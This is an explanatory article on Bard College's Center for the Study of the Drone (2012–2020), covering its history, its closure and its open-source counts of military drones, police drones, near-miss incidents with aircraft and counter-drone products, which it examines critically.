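# The Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College, 2012–2020

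## How the Center began, worked and closed

The Center for the Study of the Drone was a small research center at Bard, a liberal arts college in Annandale-on-Hudson, New York. Two Bard undergraduates, Arthur Holland Michel and Dan Gettinger, founded it in 2012 and directed it together until it closed in spring 2020. With a handful of student assistants, they collected public information about military and civilian drones and published it free in a weekly newsletter, on a website and in reports. A drone is a vehicle with no one aboard that is steered remotely or follows its own programming. Most of the Center's studies concern aircraft. Its last two large reports were Gettinger's *The Drone Databook* (2019), an inventory of the world's military drones, and Holland Michel's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020), on drones that carry no weapons but help other weapons hit their targets.

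### Two seniors and a course

Holland Michel came up with the idea for the Center. He was majoring in history and writing, had been researching twentieth-century immigration, and wished there were an authoritative, unbiased source on drones, as Stone reported in *Meet the World's No. 1 Drone Expert* (2017), a profile for the online magazine OZY. He tried the idea out on his freshman roommate, Gettinger, who was writing his thesis on drones. Gettinger had become interested in the subject after a seminar on Thucydides got him thinking about how the ancient Greek city-states' choice of weapons shaped their strategies. The college gave the pair an office and offered to help them raise money.

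Gettinger and Holland Michel described how the center began in *Military and Civilian Implications*, an article for the spring 2014 issue of Bard College's alumni magazine. When they first discussed a center, they recalled, US drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen were peaking, and the CIA refused to acknowledge them. Supporters called the strikes more precise and humane than the alternatives. Human rights activists pointed to civilian deaths, the trauma of living under drones, and the threat to privacy. Gettinger and Holland Michel found this debate "inarticulate, misinformed, and immobilized by its own narrowness", and they thought this was because hardly anyone understood what a drone was.

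That diagnosis is only partly convincing. People can agree on every technical fact about a drone and still disagree about whether the CIA may kill a man in Pakistan. Some of the founders' students later made a similar point, arguing that the drone is simply a tool and that the policy behind it is what matters. But the diagnosis was fair about uses other than strikes. Farmers, police departments and weather researchers were starting to use drones too, and arguments about targeted killing were little help to anyone writing rules for those uses.

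In fall 2012 the two seniors recruited a group of faculty. Bard College named six of them in a press release two years later: Thomas Keenan, Gregory Moynahan, Roger Berkowitz, Maria Sachiko Cecire, Peter Rosenblum and Keith O'Hara. Keenan, who taught comparative literature and directed the college's Human Rights Project, became the Center's academic coordinator. The first drone class was a human rights seminar. In fall 2013 O'Hara, a computer scientist, taught a second course, "(De-)Coding the Drone", which he had designed with the founders. Students learned to program unmanned systems, worked through a humanities reading list, and heard guest speakers from philosophy, history, political science and the arts.

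That September the Center also helped to stage a public debate at Bard with cadets and faculty from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The motion was that drones do more good than harm. The organizers put people from both institutions on each side. In its notice of the *Bard and West Point Debate on Drones*, the Center said that the speakers had taken their positions only for the debate.

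### What the founders meant by a drone

The founders defined a drone as a machine that uses sensors to gather information about its surroundings and then uses actuators, the mechanisms that move parts such as a rudder, to change its own position or act on something around it. It may need a human controller throughout or none at all. The definition includes unmanned submarines and wheeled robots, because the founders wanted the word to mean more than the popular image of an armed aircraft hunting extremists.

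The definition is so broad that a robot vacuum cleaner arguably meets it too. *The Drone Primer* (Gettinger, Holland Michel and colleagues, 2014), the Center's first handbook, conceded that technical features alone cannot define the drone, because people apply the word to too many kinds of vehicle. The definition is useful for showing where the human fits into the system. In a basic remote-controlled plane, the operator is the link between the sensors and the actuators. She watches the plane, or the video from its camera, and sends every command herself. Most drones have a computer between the operator and the actuators. The computer relays her commands, may adjust them based on sensor data, and in some systems blocks dangerous ones, such as a turn steep enough to stall the aircraft.

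Large American military drones extend this arrangement over long distances. One crew near the runway handles takeoff and landing by direct radio. Once the aircraft is out of sight, a second crew, usually at a base in Virginia or Nevada, controls it by satellite, sometimes from more than 7,000 miles away.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a function, such as navigating or detecting objects, without a person directing each step. In their handbook, Gettinger and colleagues described it as a gradient with no clear dividing line. They explained that engineers grade a machine by how well it completes the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making by the American military strategist John Boyd. A drone that flies between GPS points that someone entered before takeoff is near the bottom. They observed that this differs less from piloted flight than it sounds,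 because a person still gives the instructions, only earlier. Drones that follow a target or coordinate with one another in a swarm are higher up. Their most advanced military example was the X-47B, an experimental US Navy jet that had landed on an aircraft carrier in July 2013 with no pilot controlling it remotely. Even so, they judged that no machine of the time could make fully autonomous decisions.

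An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many armed drones are not autonomous weapons. The Reaper, a large US Air Force drone, carries missiles and bombs, but its crew decides when to fire. A surveillance drone could fly its whole route and pick out vehicles on the ground by itself while carrying no weapon. This possibility is important in Holland Michel's later research.

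Gettinger and colleagues gave two reasons why an army would want a machine to decide. An enemy can attack the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a machine may be able to process information and react faster than any human. They also reported a disagreement about the ethics, without resolving it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that autonomous machines would behave better than soldiers because they can stick to the rules of war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted an international ban, arguing that machines cannot handle complex ethical situations.

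### The newsletter and the handbook

The Weekly Roundup began in early 2013 as a mailing to the students in that first human rights seminar. By the hundredth issue, *Weekly Roundup 1/26/15* (2015), it had thousands of subscribers. Each issue listed short items, each followed by its source. The hundredth covered a US strike in Pakistan that had reportedly killed four people, and the end of a closely watched legal case in which the hobbyist Raphael Pirker agreed to pay the federal aviation regulator $1,100 instead of a $10,000 fine. It also included items on a Mexican cartel's drone that crashed in a Tijuana parking lot with six pounds of methamphetamine, and on a Broadway play about a drone operator. Keenan, who was the Center's academic coordinator and so not a neutral judge, called the Roundup "one of the most authoritative sources anywhere" for drone news.

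Reading the world's drone news every week prepared the Center well for open-source research, which became its specialty. This research uses only material that anyone can obtain, such as official records, photographs, satellite images and press reports. Outsiders studying a secret CIA campaign had few other sources. The weakness of the method is that researchers can end up repeating their sources' errors and lies. Gettinger and colleagues were aware of this by 2014, when Iran announced that it had copied an American RQ-170 spy drone that had come down on its territory. They saw no evidence that the copy worked and advised caution about all such claims.

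Tim Kidwell, an editor at the bimonthly magazine *Drone360*, told Stone that he admired the volume and quality of the Center's work, but he too cautioned that much of the available information was flawed and "skews their data", as it did everyone's. Stone's example was the value of the drone industry. One estimate for 2016 was about $4.5 billion, and others were as high as $127 billion.

*The Drone Primer* came out in September 2014, free in print and online. It was written to address a shortage of impartial introductions to drones, with short chapters on how they work, their military history, their spread, the laws of war, autonomy, privacy, journalism and American aviation rules. It also included a portfolio of drone art, which Bard believed to be a first for a publication of this kind. One chapter traced the fear of drones to old stories of flying monsters such as the harpies of Greek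 myth. Another discussed Mahwish Chishty, who paints drones in the style of decorated Pakistani trucks.

The writers declared that they had no political agenda, and the chapter on law is fairly consistent with that. They laid out the Obama administration's case for strikes outside declared war zones alongside the critics' reply that strikes without the consent of Pakistan or Yemen violate the UN Charter. The chapter on strategy is less balanced, because they stated as fact that drones help ground forces tell civilians from combatants, a claim close to what supporters and opponents of the strikes were disputing.

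### From drone art to policy research

In the 2014 press release, the Center's mission was to bring together the sciences, the humanities and the arts and to encourage "new creative research". The Human Rights Project's *Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard*, a short web entry, still describes it as a "research and art community" and lists it under student initiatives. Within a few years the founders had rewritten the mission. The new one, stated on the Center's *About* page, was to give "stakeholders, policy-makers, and the public" the means to debate drones and develop policies for them. It no longer mentioned the arts, and the Center listed a presence in Washington, D.C., as well as in Annandale.

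In spring 2016 Keenan and the two founders led a seminar on whether drones are a revolutionary technology, which Holland Michel described in *The Drone Revolutions*. The students worked largely from primary documents, including government reports, regulations, archival material and promotional videos. Sessions covered art, targeted killing, aviation rules, the spread of drones to countries such as China and Iran, and degrees of autonomy in weapons. In the session on autonomy, the class discussed a distinction common in military debates between a human "in the loop", who must approve the machine's action before it acts, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. The seminar ended with individual research assignments, which the Center planned to build into a published report. The students never agreed on whether drones are revolutionary, though they tended to think that drones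 had changed war more than they had changed commerce.

Demand probably had something to do with the change. Holland Michel told Stone that he had first seen the Center as a short-term experiment. After Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance in 2013, researchers and journalists started coming to him for data and quotes, which gave the Center good reason to produce more data. Some of the older interests lasted, and in 2017 Holland Michel was still helping to put Lady Gaga's flying dress into a museum exhibit. By the end, though, the Center's newsletter, the Roundup, had changed as well. In March 2020 it still had a section headed "Commentary, Analysis, and Art", but that section listed no artworks in either the March 10 issue or the final one. Both issues had a section of contracts and company news.

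### Money and staff

Records of the Center's finances are sparse and include no amounts. The Open Society Foundations, George Soros's grantmaking network, paid for part of *The Drone Databook* and made *Unarmed and Dangerous* possible; both publications thank it in their acknowledgments. The Serotas, a Bard family, endowed a semester-long student research fellowship in memory of Kevin Serota, a drone engineer who died in December 2015, according to Bard College's announcement *Elena Botts '18 Named Inaugural Serota Fellow*. Holland Michel was a project partner of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. The Norwegian defense ministry funded a PRIO study of counter-drone systems (equipment that detects or stops drones), but there is no sign that any of that money reached Bard.

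The Center asked its readers for money too. *A Message from the CSD*, an undated year-end appeal for tax-deductible gifts, mentions that year's publications on loitering munitions, small armed drones that circle an area and destroy themselves by striking a target. The Center's report on those weapons appeared in February 2017, so the appeal most likely went out at the end of that year. In it, the Center credited donors with keeping the research and the Roundup free.

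In 2017, Stone found the Center staffed by its two directors and "a small team of student interns." It offered Bard undergraduates paid research and editorial assignments, which it advertised under *Bard Student Opportunities*. According to the acknowledgments in the Center's last two reports, Gettinger wrote the *Databook* and Holland Michel edited it, with editorial help from five other people, a designer, and advice from five outside experts. Holland Michel wrote *Unarmed and Dangerous*, and Gettinger edited it and did the layout, with help from two other people. In practice, the Center was two researchers and their assistants, and it would have been hard to keep going without either researcher.

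### The closure

On March 10, 2020, the Center announced in its *Weekly Roundup 3/10/20* (2020) that the newsletter would stop on March 30 "as the Center winds down its operations". The same issue announced *Unarmed and Dangerous*. Readers who wanted the newsletter to continue in some form had until March 18 to fill in a survey. *Weekly Roundup 3/30/20* (2020) was the last issue "for the time being" and came with a large update to the *Databook*. At about the same time, the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems described the Center as "likely winding down" in its introduction to an interview with Gettinger (*Five Good Questions*). According to its website, the Center ended active operations in spring 2020 and will keep its publications online in perpetuity. Bard seems to have been slow to reflect the closure, since a college news item of May 22, 2020 still called Gettinger codirector.

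None of these notices includes a reason, and neither founder appears to have given one in public.

The Center may have closed for lack of money. It gave its work away, relied at least partly on grants and gifts, and announced its closure in the same issue as the second report that Open Society had funded. The timing would make sense if the grants covered those projects and nothing replaced them. But the terms of the grants are not public, and the Center might also have finished two large reports before closing for some other reason.

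The founders may have been ready to move on. They had run the Center since they were students, and Holland Michel had published a book on aerial surveillance in June 2019. By April 20, 2020, three weeks after the last Roundup, the host of a Carnegie Council podcast was introducing him as a senior fellow at the Council and a past codirector of the Center (*Ethics, Surveillance, & the Coronavirus Pandemic*). He could also have sought the fellowship because the Center was closing. The fellowship did not necessarily require him to leave Bard, since the Center had cosponsored two panels at the Council in early 2014.

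The pandemic is the weakest of the three explanations. The World Health Organization declared it on March 11, the day after the Center's notice, which already included an end date and a reader survey, so the decision must have been somewhat older. The March 10 issue contained no news about the coronavirus, though the March 30 issue was full of it. Perhaps the pandemic ruined a late chance of rescue, but it is unlikely to have started the closure. The other two explanations, expiring grants and restless founders, are hard to rank because they could easily have been parts of the same decision.

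Holland Michel worked at the Carnegie Council, a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, and then as a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, according to his Carnegie Council profile. Gettinger became an independent consultant and an analyst at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, and wrote *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a book on armed drones.

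## The Drone Databook: an inventory of military drones from open sources

In September 2019, Gettinger published *The Drone Databook*, a 353-page book that profiles 101 countries. Its main finding was that 95 of them had military drones in service, 58 percent more than about a decade earlier. The 2019 count is well documented, but the 58 percent increase depends on a 2010 count without comparable documentation.

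### How Gettinger made the inventory

The research took a year. Armed forces differ a great deal in how much they publish about their equipment, and much of what they publish is not in English, so Gettinger searched in many languages. A search for "drone" alone would miss a lot, because Turkish sources call a drone an İHA, Russian ones a БПЛА and many Latin American ones a VANT. The Drone Databook includes a glossary of these terms. Beyond the Center's usual open sources, Gettinger used videos, social media posts, technical data, books and research papers, and looked up some sales in the public arms-export database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Regional specialists advised him on how forces are organized and how to translate names.

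He then sorted his information on each country under up to six headings: inventory, personnel, infrastructure, operations, development and exports. The inventory is a table that gives each model's maker, country of origin, weight class, year of introduction, operating branch and, where he could find it, the number acquired. Retired models go in a second table and planned purchases in a list. For each unit, he noted whether flying drones was its main job, one of several or a minor one. He also separated bases with recent or sustained drone activity from places that may have hosted a few test flights.

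The Drone Databook lists one drone model for Afghanistan's army, the ScanEagle, a small American surveillance aircraft. The army had 128 of them in 16 systems (a system is a set of several aircraft), and four detachments flew them.

Australia's army had bought 18 Shadows, a larger American surveillance drone, and Gettinger estimated that about 15 were left. Australia's entry also lists the much bigger Triton and Reaper, with introduction dates of 2023 and 2022. Australia had chosen both but received neither, so adding up the rows would overstate its fleet by as many as 22 large drones.

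When the evidence was uncertain, Gettinger added a note and generally made the more cautious judgment about whether something was in use. He left out non-military agencies' drones, land and water vehicles, and most military drones from before the 1980s.

He graded every model by its maximum take-off weight, using three classes from NATO's guidance for training drone operators:

| Class | Take-off weight | Typical endurance | Typical range | Countries, 2019 | Models in service, 2019 |
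|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | under 150 kg | 1 to 3 hours | up to 80 km | 85 | 107 |
| II | 150 to 600 kg | 10 hours | 100 to 200 km | 44 | 36 |
| III | over 600 kg | 24 hours or more | several thousand km for some | 31 | 28 |

Most Class I drones are used only for surveillance, while some Class II models and many Class III ones can carry weapons. NATO divides Class I further into micro, mini and small, but Gettinger merged these for simplicity and put loitering munitions in the same class. As a result, Class I ranges from an 18-gram, pocket-sized helicopter to aircraft several thousand times heavier.

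### What the count came to

Gettinger found 171 models in service, 269 units that flew them, and 236 bases and test sites. Of the 173 units he could date, 113 had formed in the preceding ten years. Of the 95 countries, 63 relied mostly or wholly on foreign drones. Excluding China, Israel and the United States, 79 countries flew at least one model from those three. He believed at least ten countries had carried out drone strikes: Azerbaijan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

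The Databook's entries on training are sometimes more informative than its inventories. South Korea had about as many drones as expected for its size, but its military planned to train thousands of people to fly small ones. In Axios' *The military drone bonanza*, Gettinger said the country expected small drones to be everywhere on future battlefields.

The total number of aircraft is the least reliable of the main figures. Gettinger confirmed 21,000 and thought the real number was probably above 30,000. He had quantities for only about two-thirds of the systems in service, and his estimates omit several countries, including China and Iran, which both have large stocks. He did not explain how he reached 30,000, but dividing 21,000 by two-thirds gives a similar figure, 31,500. That calculation assumes that the uncounted systems average about as many aircraft each as the counted ones, but they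 may average far more because they include China's.

The total could also be too high, because the tables mostly record how many drones a country acquired, and some of those may have crashed. It also counts all drones equally, though they differ greatly. Australia's army had 350 Phantoms, consumer quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI, and they add as much to the total as 350 Reapers would.

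### Checking the class counts

A country that flies small, medium and large drones appears in all three class totals, which is why 85, 44 and 31 add up to far more than 95. Gettinger also reported how much overlap there was: 49 countries had at least two classes, and 18 of those had all three. Counting each country once gives 95. The second class adds 49, and the third adds another 18:

95 + 49 + 18 = 162

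The class totals add up to 160.

Overlap cannot explain the missing two, since the first sum already allows for it. At least one of the six numbers must be wrong or mean something slightly different. Perhaps two of the 95 countries had drones that Gettinger could not assign to a class. They would count toward the 95 but not toward any class total, and the sum would be exactly 160. Or he may have revised a profile late and missed one of the totals. The *Databook* has a similar slip elsewhere, with 269 units in the text and 268 in a note under a chart.

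A gap of two is about 1 percent, too small to affect any of his conclusions. This check can only catch addition errors, so it doesn't show that the inventory is accurate to within 1 percent. If a country had kept its drones secret, they would be missing from every total, and the sums would still agree.

### The missing source for 2010

The 58 percent increase is from 60 countries in 2010 to 95 in 2019. The trade publication Defense Daily repeated both numbers. The *Databook* gives the figure of 60 alongside a pair of maps and cites no source for it.

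Gettinger most likely calculated the figure from his own tables by counting the countries that had a drone in service by 2010. If so, it is probably too low, because there is less information online about older drones than about new ones. Some of the retired models in his tables also have no known retirement date, which would make it hard to tell which countries were still flying them in 2010.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a higher count at the time in *Nonproliferation* (2012). It found that at least 76 countries had acquired drones by December 2011, up from about 41 in its 2004 report. Gettinger listed the 2012 report among earlier studies and warned that their figures might not match his.

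The counts differ partly because GAO counted countries that had acquired a drone, while Gettinger counted armed forces with drones in service. Of the 76 countries on GAO's published list, four (Angola, Libya, Panama, and Trinidad and Tobago) have no profile in the *Databook*. Three more (Botswana, Ivory Coast, and Morocco) appear there only as countries with retired or planned drones.

If all seven had already stopped flying drones by the end of 2011, the rise would be from 69 countries to 95, or 38 percent. If none had, the rise would be 25 percent. These estimates are rough, since other countries on the list may also have stopped and later started again. The 58 percent figure is probably too high, but drones spread quickly on any of these baselines.

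Two counts from the middle of the decade also fit a slower increase better. In 2015, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of countries with drones at over 90, but that figure included non-state groups. In May 2016, Peter W. Singer of New America, another think tank, said he and his colleagues had documented at least 80 countries with unmanned systems in their militaries.

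### Seven more countries in six months

By March 2020 the count had reached 102, according to *Drone Databook Update* (Gettinger, 2020). Gettinger did not specify which seven countries were new, but comparing the two publications suggests they were the Bahamas, Ghana, Libya and Niger, which had no profile in 2019, and Cyprus, Guyana and Morocco, which had a profile but no active drones.

Five of the seven have an introduction date of 2019, so most of the increase seems to come from new purchases. Cyprus bought four Israeli Aerostars to monitor its waters during a dispute with Turkey over natural gas. Guyana's army bought five drones from a start-up. Libya's Government of National Accord received at least 12 Bayraktar TB2s, a Turkish drone that can carry weapons.

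Better information also played some part. Drones dated to 2019 may have arrived before or after the *Databook* came out, and the UN report that documented Libya's did not appear until December. Two of the seven, Libya and Morocco, were not new to drones, since both were on GAO's list in 2012. For Ghana, Gettinger relied on video of a Chinese drone in a military parade, which did not show how long the army had owned it.

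The Bahamas is the most doubtful of the seven. The evidence was a news report of a $17 million contract for 55 drones, with no date of introduction. Gettinger was stricter with Botswana. Local press reported that three Israeli systems arrived there in 2017 or 2018, but he could not establish what had become of them and left the country under pending acquisitions. Classifying a country as active or pending was sometimes a matter of judgment, and the headline number could easily change by one or two.

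The update to The Drone Databook contained more than 100 additions, changes and corrections, covering nearly 50 countries. Some corrected mistakes in the original. The Databook had given too early an end date for Spain's drone operations in Iraq and had named the wrong South Korean unit as the operator of a large surveillance drone. Other changes recorded events, such as France's arming of its Reapers and its first drone strike, in Mali in December 2019.

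### Which programs lasted

The *Databook* also covers 58 development projects in at least 24 countries, 36 of them for Class III drones. Because it is an inventory taken at one moment, it cannot show how many of these drones will ever reach a military unit. An earlier study from the Center, *The Drone Revolution Revisited* (Holland Michel and Gettinger, 2016), gives some idea of this by tracing what became of 30 machines that Singer had described in *Wired for War*, his 2009 book on military robots.

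The research came from the spring 2016 seminar at Bard, where each student investigated two systems. The founders added six newer ones, such as China's CH-4, an armed drone resembling the Reaper. Of the 36 systems in total, 22 operated in the air, 12 on the ground and two at sea, and all but five were American.

Of Singer's 30, 13 were active or deployed in 2016, three were in development, and 14 had ended. Ten of the 30 were already deployed in 2009, and eight of those still were in 2016. Another 17 were in development in 2009. By 2016, five of those had come into use, nine had ended, and the other three were still in development or had given way to a successor.

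The main cautionary example was Future Combat Systems, a US Army program to equip ground units with a network of unmanned vehicles and other new technology, at a projected cost of up to $200 billion. The Army cancelled it in 2009 after spending about $14 billion. The schedule was too fast for the technology to be developed in time. In 2003 the Army announced that the program had passed a major milestone, although some people thought parts of the technology needed another decade.

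Other programs failed for more ordinary reasons. The Marines gave up on a four-legged robot meant to carry soldiers' loads because it was too loud, after the program had cost about $42 million. The Army sent three armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq but used them only in fixed positions to guard bases. A colonel on the program said that "nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot."

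Many of the programs that survived were modest. The PackBot, a tracked robot 60 centimeters long, helps soldiers dispose of bombs. The Raven is a 1.9-kilogram surveillance plane that a soldier launches by throwing it. Both met a need that troops already had. But there are exceptions, such as the Global Hawk, a huge and expensive surveillance drone that entered service. Holland Michel and Gettinger left the question of why some programs thrive to later research.

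Singer had also picked the machines in their sample because they seemed to herald the future, so it probably included more that were unlikely to succeed than a random sample would have. And the labels describe formal military programs, so they can be misleading about the machines themselves. For example, they labeled the Aerostar inactive in 2016, three years before Cyprus bought four.

### Counting since 2020

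No one appears to have updated the free country-by-country inventory after March 2020. Librarians at the Naval Postgraduate School still direct readers to the *Databook*, with a warning that it has ceased publication. Later researchers have mostly counted drone sales rather than the drones each country holds.

The largest public effort is by CNAS (2024), which had earlier worked with the Center on an online drone database. CNAS researcher Molly Campbell compiled a dataset of international military drone transfers from 1995 to September 1, 2023. The Filing Drawer's *droning on* counts 633 transfers in it and assumes that secrecy has hidden others. According to UAS Vision's *CNAS Releases Open Source Dataset on Drone Proliferation*, six countries acquired their first military drones in 2022, and all six bought the TB2. Adding them to Gettinger's 102 gives only a rough total of 108, because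 the two lists follow different rules and may overlap. Sales records also omit drones that a country makes for itself and do not show whether imported drones still fly.

There is a firmer recent figure for armed medium-altitude drones, the category that includes the Reaper and the TB2. CND Salisbury's *Armed Drone Proliferation*, a campaign group's report, reports that 48 states operate them and that 23 of those states got their first from Turkey. In March 2020, Gettinger had found only 35 countries with a Class III drone, armed or unarmed. His account of the suppliers is also most out of date for this category. In 2019 he named China, Israel and the United States as the main sources of foreign drones, but by 2021 Turkey was the largest supplier, according to UAS Vision.

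The war in Ukraine has made Gettinger's total of 30,000 aircraft useless as a guide to current numbers. In October 2024, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make four million drones a year, more than 130 times as many. In July 2026, Russia's defense ministry said that its army's supply of drones had more than doubled compared with 2025, according to a headline on the *military drones* page of Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet. Both claims come from governments at war, and Zelensky's was about capacity. They also aren't directly comparable with Gettinger's total. He estimated how many drones armed forces owned at one time, whereas many of the drones in Ukraine are cheap and explode on their first mission, so an army can use a great many in a year without owning many at once.

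Military drone exports have also shifted toward the war in Ukraine. The United States and Iran accounted for 86 percent of the world's military drone exports in recent years, according to SIPRI data cited in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026). Factory output is harder to track, even for the United States. *The U.S. Aerial Drone Market*, from CSET at Georgetown University, found large gaps in the public data on U.S. manufacturing capacity.

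A new *Databook* would need finer categories for small drones, since Class I now covers most of what the two armies use up every day. It would also have to include non-state groups, which a count of countries leaves out. Allen (2026) argues in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* that easier access to drones has given these groups an advantage in Africa.

The older entries are still valuable as history because they include dates, places and sources. One of the last entries Gettinger added records that Ukraine's air force made its first operational flights with the TB2 in March 2020, almost two years before Russia's full-scale invasion.

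## Counts from public records: police drones, near misses, counter-drone products and Pentagon budgets

The *Databook* was the Center's largest count, but Gettinger and Holland Michel had been compiling counts since 2015. They tallied police drones, near misses between drones and aircraft, counter-drone products, and the Pentagon's spending on drones. Most of these counts came out in more than one edition, so readers can check how much of the growth between editions was real and how much came from better searching.

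### Police drones and local laws

The Center published three counts of the American police, fire and emergency agencies that had drones. *Public Safety Drones 2017* (Center for the Study of the Drone, 2017) listed 347 agencies. *Public Safety Drones* (Gettinger, 2018) raised the total to 910, and *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition* (Gettinger, 2020) put it at 1,578 by March 2020.

| Edition | Agencies with drones | In law enforcement | Share |
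|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 347 | at least 217 | 63% |
| May 2018 | 910 | 599 | 66% |
| March 2020 | 1,578 | 1,103 | 70% |

The Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns to limit federal power, broke down the first edition's count by type of agency, and 217 is the sum of the sheriffs' offices and police departments in that breakdown. The percentages are shares of the agencies that had drones, not of all American police departments.

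Gettinger found the agencies mainly through local news stories, documents such as contracts and meeting minutes, and the records of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace. He counted any non-federal agency that owned at least one drone, but not departments that only borrowed a neighbor's drone or hired a local pilot.

This method is slow to pick up new programs. The first edition counted 167 agencies that got drones in 2016, according to the Daily Herald's *How U.S. police departments are using drones*. A year later Gettinger put the number at 258, so the first count had left out about a third. Part of the improvement came from a list of agencies with FAA permission to fly, which the FAA released after a request from the public-records website MuckRock. Gettinger added 94 agencies from the list, confirming each with a second source.

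Comparing the published totals therefore exaggerates the growth. Those totals rose 162 percent in 13 months, from 347 to 910. By Gettinger's later dating, the number of agencies with drones rose 82 percent during 2017, from 406 to 740, and by May 2018 it was slightly more than double the figure for the end of 2016. The 2020 edition lists 668 more agencies than the 2018 edition, but Gettinger wrote only that "over 500" had acquired drones in between, so some of the added agencies probably already had drones when the 2018 edition came out.

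His figure of 2,826 drones is rougher. He knew of 431 agencies with more than one drone, averaging 3.9 each, or about 1,680 in total. Adding one drone for each of the other 1,147 agencies gives almost exactly his figure. He seems to have assumed a single drone wherever he had no evidence of more, which would make the figure a minimum.

The drone maker DJI helped pay for the 2020 edition. Gettinger counted 924 agencies that used at least one DJI model, close to nine in ten of those whose drones he could identify. DJI's funding is an obvious conflict of interest, although the Center stated that it kept sole control of the research. The funding probably did not distort the result, because DJI's share was already 83 percent in the 2018 edition, which acknowledges no money from the company.

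Of the 910 agencies with drones in 2018, only 80 also flew crewed aircraft. City police forces with drones had 272 employees on average, compared with 2,409 for those with crewed aircraft. In 2020 the median cost of an agency's drone equipment was $12,000. Gettinger identified how 283 agencies had funded their drones: 118 used donations, 80 used grants, 53 used seized or other funds, and 32 used their regular budgets. Drones let small departments that could not have afforded a helicopter watch from the air, and local politicians may often have had no budget vote on acquiring them.

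The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency cites the 2020 edition of the count in the first footnote of its *Public Safety Unmanned Aircraft System Resource Guide* (2021). The citation is evidence that federal officials found the count useful, though not that it changed a policy.

The Center also studied the rules for flying drones. In *Local and State Drone Laws*, Holland Michel (2017) searched the internet and municipal code websites and found 133 localities with drone rules, in 31 states and with a combined population of more than 30 million. (The Center's web page for the study, *Drones at Home*, gives 135 localities.) He included only rules that explicitly mention drones, which leaves out older Peeping Tom laws that might also cover a drone with a camera. He offered the result as a broad sample, and it probably underrepresents towns that don't put their codes online.

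Of the 133 localities, 127 restricted private flying and either exempted the police or did not mention them. The other six restricted police or other government use. Towns mostly wrote rules for hobbyists and businesses while their police departments bought the same consumer drones. Some states filled part of this gap by limiting police use in state law.

Many of the local rules also had a weak legal basis. The FAA maintains that it alone may regulate the use of airspace, yet more than 60 localities restricted flights over public spaces. Sixteen had drone rules in states that had barred local governments from making certain kinds. In Newton, Massachusetts, a drone owner was already suing the city over its permit requirement and flight restrictions.

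### Near misses

The near-miss study is the Center's most disputed count. Gettinger and Holland Michel (2015), in *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters*, began with more than 1,000 reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, most of which the FAA had released after media requests and a leak. They removed duplicates and reports in which no drone had interfered with a crewed aircraft. They also corrected mistakes. For example, the FAA had placed an incident near Rhode Island's PVD airport at PDV, in Plovdiv, Bulgaria. The final count was 921 incidents between December 2013 and September 2015.

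They classed an incident as a close encounter if the drone came within 500 feet of the aircraft, if the pilot declared a near midair collision or took evasive action, or if the pilot's description suggested danger, such as "almost hit." The rest were sightings, in which someone saw a drone near an airport or aircraft, or above its legal ceiling of 400 feet, without a clear risk of collision. They counted 327 close encounters, or 35.5 percent of incidents, and 594 sightings. Ninety of the close encounters involved commercial jets.

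The Academy of Model Aeronautics, an association of model aircraft hobbyists, had got a far lower figure from the FAA's data, 3.5 percent, by counting only reports that mention a near midair collision or an evasive maneuver. The two groups disagreed again over the next 582 reports, which the FAA released in March 2016. Holland Michel and Gettinger's *Analysis of New Drone Incident Reports* classed just over a third as close encounters, according to the Academy's *FAA More Accurately Characterizes Drone Sightings, But More Analysis Needed* (2016). In its own analysis, the Academy (2016) found evasive action in only 14 of them, or 2.4 percent, and attributed the difference to the lack of an objective standard.

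Most of the gap comes from the 500-foot rule. In 241 of the 327 close encounters, the reported distance was less than 500 feet. Pilots estimated these distances while busy and moving very fast, and Gettinger and Holland Michel warned readers to treat them as approximate. But the errors would have to be large to bring the total down to the hobbyists' level. In 158 incidents the reported distance was under 200 feet, so the drone would still have been within 500 feet even if it was two and a half times as far away as reported.

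Misidentification is a more serious problem, because an object reported as a drone may have been a bird. Pilots compared some objects to a crab or a dishwasher. Gettinger and Holland Michel could identify the general type of drone in only about 340 of the 921 incidents. The highest sighting was at 29,000 feet over Alma, Georgia, far above where people fly consumer quadcopters. One Cessna pilot heard a thump at about 4,500 feet and later found two gouges in the aircraft but no blood. The lack of blood makes a bird less likely, but it doesn't prove that the object was a drone.

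A federal intelligence official compared the Center's list with non-public records to make sure no major incident was missing. This check could not identify reports in which the pilot had mistaken a balloon for a drone.

Gettinger and Holland Michel also drew on the reasoning of the UK Airprox Board, which investigates near misses. In one case, the crew of a Boeing 737 reported a black and white drone with four rotors about 300 meters away. The board decided the drone had probably been closer because the crew could see so much detail. That reasoning is sensible if the object was a drone, but if the crew mistook something else for one, the detail was part of the mistake and the reasoning would make a false report look more dangerous.

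The reports are a poor guide to trends as well. The study includes 70 incidents from the first seven months of 2014 and 585 from the same months of 2015. An FAA spokesperson told the Center that there were more drone users, but also that the pilots and controllers who file reports were more aware of drones. Ninety percent of the incidents with a known altitude took place above 400 feet, which is unsurprising because most of the pilots were above that height.

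### Counter-drone products

Counter-drone products are easier to find because their makers want customers to know about them. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that the first edition of the Center's list, in February 2018, had 235 products from 155 companies. In *Counter-Drone Systems*, Holland Michel (2019) listed 537 products from 277 firms and partnerships in 38 countries. He cautioned that the market had not grown by the full difference, because a few of the additions had already been on sale in early 2018. He had also removed 24 products that no longer seemed active.

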